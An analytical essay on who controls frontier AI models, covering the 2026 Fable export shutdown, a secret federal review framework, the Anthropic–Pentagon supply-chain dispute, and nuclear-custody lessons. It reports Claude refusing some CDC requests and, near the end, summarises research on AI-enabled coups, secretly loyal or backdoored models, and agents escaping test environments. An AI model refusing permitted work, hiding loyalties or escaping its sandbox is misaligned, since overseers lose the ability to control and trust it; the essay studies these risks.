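The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The company dropped the suit once access returned, before a judge had to rule, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. As of early December 2026, neither the courts nor Congress appears to have settled whether hosted access is an export. The government has used the power once, for eighteen days, and nobody knows whether it would survive a legal challenge.

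### Voluntary review and approved customers

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that suggested the government would take a gentler approach. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section on these arrangements authorises mandatory licensing.

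That disclaimer prevented officials from reading a licensing power into the order, but it did not remove the powers they had under other laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department relied on export-control law instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a different weakness, that a voluntary review has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

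On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it generally, and said it was doing so at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as evidence that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same complaint from the right, calling the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime on the day of OpenAI's preview.

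"Voluntary" is probably still legally accurate, because the order gave nobody the power to punish OpenAI for releasing its model. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best products in an evening, so it had reason to fear what the person making the request might do if it refused.

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a body that collects reports of flaws, coordinates their verification and decides which are most urgent. The document contains nothing about approving the users of AI models.

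That Friday, however, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that get their most capable cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One source said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies got access to new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

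CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model early, while the official's denial was about whether a company may release one. The June order openly provides for officials to help choose trusted partners, so the disagreement is about whether a company can ignore their advice, which isn't specified in any public document.

The administration finished its review framework around 1 August and showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies there agreed to the framework, but that the public would not see it. The rules for deciding which models it covers are secret, and so is the list of trusted partners. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy as saying that it exempts open-weight models.

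Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed requests on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the biggest companies know the rules and many smaller ones don't. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it, and it does not appear to have been published by early December.

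In 2026 anyone with a credit card can use the model, but the rules for reviewing it are secret. There is a fair argument for keeping the government's hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worried American officials most. But this does not justify hiding the procedure. A company could know who decides, how long a review may take and how to appeal without seeing the test questions. In 1947 the number of bombs was secret, but anyone could read the Act that set out who held them and who could release them.

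The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, imagines officials approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. It offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, but if officials did, the excluded party might never find out. Congress could require disclosure and court review. The think tank mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to write rules.

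### What the government could reach without the weights

On 12 June the United States took a model off sale worldwide in one evening, faster than the AEC could have assembled a bomb. Anthropic obeyed because it is an American company with offices, bank accounts and executives that an American court can reach. The government did not hold the weights, the chips or the keys, and it sent nobody to a data centre. Of the five things a custodian might hold, it had taken a veto over access, which it then used to influence how Anthropic updated the safeguards.

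The government could not use the veto precisely. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off every American, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos to find flaws before criminals did. Those partners waited at least two weeks to regain access, and some foreign partners waited longer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that close allies had already been relying on Mythos to check critical systems. The order therefore created a security problem for them, though the United States intended it as a safety measure.

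The government also could not recall the answers Fable had given during its three days on sale. Anyone who had used it to find a software flaw on 10 June still knew about the flaw on 13 June. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, several models that stayed available throughout, one of them Chinese, could find the same flaws. An order to Anthropic does not affect those models, and it would not have affected a stolen copy of Fable.

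The shutdown also became harder for the government to sustain over time, because each day without Fable cost Anthropic sales and gave its customers a reason to look elsewhere. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders, though it had presumably already planned the release. Omran Sharaf, an official in the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that strategic partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed. Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which was one reason the government wanted a quick settlement. Because the harm grows each day, a shutdown is useful in an emergency but a poor way to keep a dangerous model off the market permanently.

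Reviewing models before release avoids some of this, because nobody depends on an unreleased model yet. But it also delays the release. If the developer has a five-month lead over models that anyone can download, a 30-day review can use up a fifth of it, and the review also holds up the trusted partners who are supposed to use that lead to repair their systems. The delay would be shorter if officials tested the model while the developer was still finishing it.

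The AEC kept every bomb until the president ordered its release, so doing nothing was safe. A model on sale stays available unless the government acts, and the government cannot act until it learns of a problem. In June it learned of one because researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had been testing the model.

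## Who may change or withdraw a model the armed forces use

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable because the government did not want foreigners to use it. Less than four months earlier, the armed forces had wanted to use the company's models without conditions, and Anthropic had refused.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) argued with the generals for years over who should hold the bombs, but both sides worked for the president, who could settle the matter with an order. The AEC also could not deliver a bomb on condition that the Air Force use it only against certain targets. Anthropic doesn't work for the president, and it could set conditions because it was selling its model under contract.

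### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic's terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

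For a while, nobody in the department seemed to object. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do so much with people's data. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

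Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too risky to buy and too important to do without.

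Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal power to order this. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

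Trump and Hegseth both gave the armed forces up to six months to stop using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic said the department contradicted itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The delay shows how dependent the department had become on Claude in about a year.

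### What the maker can do once a copy is installed

The government's case began with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If he was right, the department had something like a bomb that its manufacturer could switch off remotely. He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

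Anthropic told the courts that it had no switch for turning off a model the Pentagon had deployed. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports its position that it could not see such a model or control it by technical means. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public-sector work, gave more detail in a declaration. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. A monitoring program in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. An installed model does not drift, because its weights stay as they were on delivery. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test and approve before use.

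Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the department runs these systems and could have contradicted him, and it did not. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. So Anthropic cannot change a version already installed, turn it off or watch it being used.

Michael could point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Nobody suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but a government scientist had still needed the company's help to get an answer.

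The other incident concerned the American operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about how Anthropic's technology was used in the raid. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he did not object to the use. Anthropic cannot read the military's requests, so it presumably heard about the raid some other way.

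If the department had broken its promise to observe the two restrictions, Anthropic might never have known. This also weakens Hegseth's public claim that Anthropic wanted a "veto" over operations. Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

### How two courts reached different answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over months of emails, so she did not think the definition applied. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of the company's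 statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also wrote that the department was free to buy its AI from somebody else.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a wider definition of supply chain risk. It includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use.

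Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that Anthropic's training met this definition. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas answered the point about the missing switch by arguing that the department will need later versions of Claude, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version when training it.

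He had signalled this in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing he suggested setting aside the "kill switch" worry, because the department would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 Act lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and "maliciously", so she thought the word meant deliberate subversion and deceit. As Bot Mutiny quotes her, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would know it could be branded a security threat for refusing the secretary's demands.

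The two rulings are compatible as readings of two differently worded laws, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They are harder to reconcile on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department kept buying from it until the contract talks failed. Katsas inferred that Anthropic's refusal to agree caused the exclusion. Lin saw retaliation in events from largely the same weeks. Henderson didn't reach the question, because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion.

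The judges disagreed less on the technical question than the results suggest. Lin focused on what Anthropic could do to a model already in service, while Katsas focused on what it could do to the next one. Both seem right, because a maker that has no access to the installed copy can still train the replacement to refuse more.

The majority's answer gives too little weight to the department's own defences, though. The government did not dispute that it decides when to install a new version, and it can test the version first. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one military request in 500. If testers try 1,500 realistic requests, the chance that they see at least one wrongful refusal is

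1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

They could then keep the old version and complain. Testing is much less likely to catch a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. If somebody had trained the model to fail during an operation against a particular country, a test that never mentioned that country would miss it. But this concern applies to every developer, since they all shape their models by training, and the government offered Lin no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than the others to do this.

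On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

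### Updates, refusals and withdrawal

The armed forces depended on the AEC too. They could not make plutonium or design bombs, so every improved weapon had to come from the commission's laboratories and factories. But apart from maintenance, a bomb they received in 1951 did not change, and it would still have destroyed a city in 1953. The designers at Los Alamos also could not build a bomb that worked against one kind of target and failed against another.

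A model's maker decides what it should refuse, and those decisions apply every time someone uses it. The model also becomes outdated quickly. How much a military customer depends on the maker after delivery varies with the kind of access it has.

| | Hosted by the maker | Copy on government or contractor machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The maker can | The government or contractor can; the maker can't unless they share records | Whoever runs the copy can |
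| Updates | The maker can change the model at any time | The maker trains a new version; the government decides whether to install it | The developer may publish a new version; each user decides whether to adopt it |
| Refusals | The maker sets them by training and by filters | The maker sets them by training; the government can change them only with readable weights | Users can remove most of them by fine-tuning |
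| Withdrawal | The maker can end access at once | The government or contractor can switch it off; the maker can only withhold the next version or sue | Nobody can recall the copies |

A hosted service gives the maker the most power, and a military that relied on one for operations would be taking a real risk. Michael's warning about a model failing in mid-battle would be fair there, whether the company was hostile or was honest but had a broken data centre.

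The middle column describes Claude Gov and the copy of o3 that OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos. The maker's leverage over these models comes mainly from future updates. If it stops supplying them, the model keeps working as before, but within a year it may be clearly worse than what a foreign company sells to the public. A government that holds readable weights could fine-tune the model to remove refusals it dislikes, if its contract allows this, but it would struggle to make the model more reliable than the maker could. So if Amodei is right that Claude cannot yet be trusted to choose targets, taking the weights away from him would not help.

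A customer can use an open-weight model without the maker's permission, but the maker still chose its training data and rewarded some answers over others, and the customer may find it hard to discover every effect of those choices. Most capable open-weight models are also Chinese, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon. Amazon's Ergo, an American alternative, is about six months behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. To be independent of companies like Anthropic, the armed forces would therefore have to accept a model about six months behind, unless the government paid to train its own.

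### Elected officials and a company with its own limits

The government's position rests on the good principle that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide how the country fights and what the law forbids, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer, whose think tank supports the administration, also filed a brief supporting the government.

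Supplier limits also pose a practical problem, because if five suppliers each forbid different uses, an officer has to know which model is in which system before giving an order. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to phone them for permission to make an exception. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes a public post in which he adds that Amodei said he would consider an exception for an incoming missile attack that could kill millions of Americans. The essay doubts Michael's candour, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits. But if the exchange happened roughly as Michael tells it, he was right to be alarmed, because a missile can arrive in half an hour and no commander should spend part of that time waiting for a supplier's permission.

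Anthropic's best argument is that it trained and tested the model, so it may know better than the customer where the model fails. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can certify a plane for ten tonnes and refuse to certify it for twenty without taking command of the Air Force. This argument applies well to autonomous weapons, because Amodei's objection was largely that Claude would make mistakes. It applies less well to surveillance. The objection there was partly technical, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it was mostly that the law permits too much, which is a political judgement the company has no special standing to make.

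A company is free not to sell, and Anthropic's lawyer argued on that basis. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports his point that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. The majority thought this was not enough, because contractors might build Claude into systems they sold to the Pentagon, and checking every use would be slow and uncertain. That concern is reasonable, but the penalty was out of proportion to the contract. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled business, while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. It is harder for a company to hold to a principle when it risks losing several times the value of the contract.

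This refusal did little to restrain the armed forces, which weakens the hope that companies will restrain them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's two exclusions covered only its own models. The power to refuse could also serve worse purposes. A different owner might deny a model to a government he disliked, or keep it from an ally at war because he had investments on the other side, and voters could not remove him.

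Anthropic was a civilian holder only in the sense that it was not part of the armed forces. Lilienthal kept the bombs from the generals because an elected president wanted him to, and he would have had to hand them over if the president had changed his mind. Amodei could keep refusing even after the president had publicly ordered him to cooperate with the phase-out and threatened him with criminal consequences. That made his company a more independent check than the AEC, but a less legitimate one. Neither the contract nor the designation settled whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a person deciding. Congress could settle both questions by statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

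## Which lessons of civilian–military control survive

In 1946 Congress settled by statute who would make atomic bombs, who would hold them and who could release them. Physical custody suits a frontier model badly, because anyone with the file can copy it and companies already sell access to it. But in the twenty years before the armed forces took over the last weapons, officials learned lessons about authority, expertise and haste that may not have depended much on the bomb's physical properties. Six of those lessons look relevant to AI. Asking which fact about the bomb made each one true helps test whether it still applies.

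### One person answers for release

Under section 6 of the Act, only the president could order weapons out of AEC custody, so the armed forces knew whom to ask. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the services needed "actual custody of the completed weapons". Lilienthal told another committee member that only the president could authorise a change. Forrestal took the request to Truman the following July, and Truman confirmed his refusal in a letter that reached Forrestal on 6 August. The U.S. Department of Defense history gives his reasons as public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the general world situation.

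Section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not restrain Truman, who used it to release nine bombs to the military in 1951. But anyone who disliked the decision knew that he had made it.

The rule was easy to apply because releasing a bomb was a single event. A developer releases a model in steps, first to its own staff, then to selected customers, then to the public, and sometimes as weights that anyone can download. A statute would have to list the steps that need permission and name the official who gives it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model should be first on that list because nobody can reverse it.

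The lesson that authority should be set out clearly in law still applies to AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut off Fable under export rules not written for hosted models, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to do so. A clear statute would not have made the decision wiser, but Anthropic would have known who could make it and how to challenge it.

### When the producer is also a user

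The AEC made the bombs and the Air Force flew the planes that would carry them, so each had some reason to question the other's figures. For the first few years, the planned size of the stockpile depended on how much the AEC could produce. In May 1949 the armed forces sent the commission a much larger requirement, which Lilienthal thought arbitrary. Truman ordered a review, and the reviewers had drafted a recommendation for more production by the time he announced the Soviet test that September. Lilienthal complained that nobody had shown the AEC any evidence for the increase. He lost the argument, but the armed forces had been forced to make their case outside the Pentagon.

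A model's developer doesn't need a separate delivery system, such as a bomber, to use what it builds. As soon as training ends, it can use the model to write software, advise executives or look for flaws in a rival's systems. Congress could forbid developers to use their own models, but they can't test a model without running it, and an inspector would struggle to tell testing from ordinary use. The separation between producer and user also breaks down on the military side, because an army that holds readable weights can fine-tune them and become a producer of sorts.

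The rule that the producer should be separate from the user fails for frontier AI, because it relied on two organisations each lacking something large and expensive that the other had. Congress could still require that the people who judge a model's safety not work for its developer. That is worth having, but the developer would still both make and use the model.

### Eleven civilians at Site Baker

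The eleven AEC employees at Site Baker in 1950 supervised two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each, 140 to 150 other technical and administrative staff, and about 200 guards, all from the armed forces. Other storage sites worked in much the same way. According to the Defense Department's history, the AEC had neither the staff nor a plan to do the work without military help.

This was awkward for the AEC, because Bradbury had based the case for civilian custody on technical skill. In February 1948 the commission's scientific advisers agreed that there were valid technical reasons to keep the bombs out of military hands for the time being. That argument could last only until the military learned the work. Two years later soldiers were doing nearly all of it, and the AEC had to defend its custody on principle. In 1951 a commissioner called that custody an empty concept, a view the staffing supported.

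The armed forces could catch up on technical knowledge because a man trained to service one bomb design could service it for years. A government custodian of AI models would have to keep catching up, because most of the people who understand each new model work for the company that made it.

The lesson that governments need people who can test the technology therefore survives, and it matters more for models than it did for bombs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models without having custody of any, and its staff can tell ministers what a model can do. A ministry that held the weights but had nobody able to test them could confirm only that it still had them.

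### Who hears before the decision

Gordon Dean, who succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, expected to be able to give the president his views whenever the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1951 he somehow found out that they had asked, and he called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the transfer when he saw Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. Dean left with the impression that the president would consult the AEC and the State Department before using a bomb, but he had no right to insist on consultation.

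Consultation may have made a difference when it took place before the president decided. In late 1952 the Defense Department wanted to ask the president for the entire stockpile. The secretary of defense shelved the plan as inadvisable for the moment after talking to the secretary of state and Dean. In June 1953 the State Department and the AEC agreed to a smaller transfer before Eisenhower approved it. The Defense Department's history doesn't record who objected in 1952, and that autumn's presidential election may have contributed as much to the delay as anything Dean said.

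Dean's late arrival in 1951 mattered less than it might have because the bombs did not reach Guam until late June, which gave Truman some eleven weeks to change his mind. A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and never get them back, so other bodies need to hear about a release beforehand. Officials can undo a shutdown, as they did with Fable, and waiting for everyone's opinion before ordering one could let an attack continue. It therefore makes sense for them to shut a model down first and explain themselves within a day or two.

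The lesson about notice survives in altered form. Notice could always come before bombs were moved, because moving them took weeks anyway. Whether notice should come before or after a decision about a model should depend on whether anybody can reverse that decision.

### A committee that could go and look

The 1946 Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it fully and currently informed. The committee could hire its own experts. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, whose amendment had created the Military Liaison Committee, did not want either committee to find "a single closed door".

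The committee's most useful work may have been a tour of NATO bases in late 1960. Some of its members went with Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos physicist, and saw how little kept allied pilots from using American bombs. They pressed the incoming administration to address the problem, and coded locks followed. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Peter Feaver, a Duke University political scientist who has studied civilian control of nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, credits "far-seeing congressional advocates" for those locks.

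The committee was well informed, but this did not make it cautious. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, chaired it from 1949 and wanted far more bombs than the AEC was making. By the time Congress abolished the committee in 1977, critics thought it too fond of the nuclear industry to oversee it properly.

The Joint Committee could follow the whole programme because one agency owned nearly all of it, at sites that members could visit. Knowledge of frontier models is scattered among several companies, the owners of their data centres and at least three parts of the government, and the administration has not published its review framework. A committee that could question only officials would learn only what they know, which in June 2026 was largely what Amazon had told them. The lesson survives if Congress also requires developers to keep the committee informed. Congress never needed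 such a requirement for bombs because no private company owned one.

### Always, never and the demand for readiness

Wainstein and colleagues write that civilians defended their custody rigidly in the early years and then relaxed it "with surprising speed". The Berlin blockade, the Korean War and the Soviet bomb each gave the armed forces a new reason to want weapons close by. In late June 1948, as the blockade began, Lilienthal conceded that the AEC could not keep custody of any weapons sent to bases overseas. Five days later Truman ordered B-29s to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

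Feaver explains the pressure with what he calls the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they order its use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with Washington. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, expands the dilemma into a trilemma, because American leaders also wanted much tighter civilian control of nuclear weapons than of ordinary ones.

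Leaders can control military weapons in two broad ways. Under assertive control, they keep the means of using a weapon away from commanders until they give the order. Under delegative control, they hand over the means in advance and trust commanders to follow the rules. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that a state may move from assertive towards delegative control as a crisis develops, because it can't risk its weapons failing when it needs them.

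Assertive control was only a small military disadvantage for the United States in 1947, when bombs were slow to assemble and no enemy had one. By the late 1950s, as Wainstein and colleagues describe, the Strategic Air Command was putting a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert. A civilian custodian looking for the right paperwork could then use up the whole warning time.

Leaders responded by delegating authority to use the weapons as well as custody of them. Feaver and Geers report that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations up to seven senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in prescribed emergencies. A commander with that authority must have everything needed to give a valid order, so he can also give an unauthorised order that looks valid to everyone below him. The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions in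 1976. Coded locks moved control back towards the centre, so civilian control did not steadily decline after civilians lost custody.

A commercial model is under something close to delegative control from the start, because customers expect it to work as soon as they pay. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and sold a model of that class to the public in June, whereas the AEC took about twenty years to give up its last weapons.

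"Never" also has to be a weaker requirement for a model than for a nuclear weapon. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000, or 1,000 a day, is dangerous. A safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent of the dangerous requests still lets one through every day, and if it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it turns away about a million. No president would have accepted that failure rate for nuclear weapons, but whoever controls a popular model has to choose a failure rate and should disclose it.

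Speed will push governments to delegate to the models themselves. Feaver and Geers pointed out in 2017 that cyber attacks share the features that led to advance authority to use nuclear weapons: they come fast and by surprise, and only specialists can deal with them. They thought the case for advance authority was stronger for nuclear air-defence missiles than for other nuclear weapons, since these missiles were useful only for a few minutes and would explode mainly over American and Canadian territory. A similar line seems sensible for AI agents. An agent could have standing permission to disconnect its own side's computers, while a person would still have to approve an attack on somebody else's.

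Tight control has a side effect, which Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more the subordinates look for ways round the rules, often without telling anyone. Officials who can't get an approved model in time for a deadline will presumably use an unapproved one on their phones.

This one needs the least change of the six lessons. Anyone designing custody for a model should assume that the controls will loosen, probably within months, and decide before a crisis what will replace them.

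### A custodian with uses for the model

The designers of atomic custody worried about soldiers. They had less reason to fear David Lilienthal, the civilian chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, because he could not have used a bomb to win an election, read his critics' mail or run a ministry without its staff. A frontier AI model could help with all of these. The person best placed to misuse a model is whoever controls it, whether a chief executive, a commissioner or a president.

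Nuclear command also faced the problem of constraining the civilian in charge. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. That rule doesn't constrain the president, though some would call it maximum civilian control. In practice, the people needed to carry out the order did. Feaver told senators in 2017 that a president ordering a first strike would need "lots of people cooperating with him", and that their questions would slow him down, The Washington Times (2017) reported. The Associated Press' *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, told the same hearing that officers could refuse an illegal launch order. Engineers could have removed those people from the launch sequence decades ago, but Feaver says every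 generation of leaders thought that would be foolhardy.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey, but a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to somebody while it appears to serve everyone, and use it to build successors with the same hidden loyalty. A few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones.

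They give an example of a custody arrangement that goes wrong. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development and compute under a single project and gives its director broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The armed forces test the models, fail to detect this loyalty, and install them in drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots.

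A coup of this sort needs armies that rely heavily on machines, and AI that outperforms the best people at strategy and weapons design. Such armies are still some way off. The hacking that a coup requires is much closer, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to break out of their test environments by July 2026. Researchers have also built demonstration models whose aims stay hidden until a particular signal appears. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a single engineer or an outside hacker could insert such a backdoor, so the culprit need not run the project.

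Smaller abuses are possible now. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, it told users when a safeguard passed their request to a weaker model, unless it suspected them of distillation. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers protested, and that Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible two days after the launch. The company had a commercial reason and corrected itself quickly. But the same technique could give an opposition party, a court or a newspaper worse answers than its rivals get, and the victims would have trouble noticing.

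Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers, thinks a coup may not be the most likely way for power to become concentrated. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she argued that a few people could also gain power gradually, without anyone planning to seize it.

### Replies to the coup warning

One reader of the Forethought work replied that leaders may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A president who believes that whoever supervises an AI laboratory could seize power has a reason to appoint a friend as supervisor. Another reader was as worried about hackers as about leaders, since anyone who impersonates a trusted official gets that official's powers. Both points count against placing great trust in one well-chosen custodian. The Forethought researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, though they think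 this would be harder once the safeguards were working.

A more surprising objection is that preventing coups could be a mistake. Some researchers fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Suppose that would destroy all the value of the future, while a human dictator would destroy only a tenth and would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20 per cent, the expected losses are

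without a coup: 0.20 × 100 = 20 per cent

with a coup: 10 per cent

On these assumptions a coup is the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeds 10 per cent. In reply, one of the Forethought researchers pointed out that somebody staging a coup has to trust AI systems with enormous power at a moment when few people will help him supervise them. If a coup still left a 15 per cent chance of an AI takeover, the expected loss would be

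0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10 = 23.5 per cent

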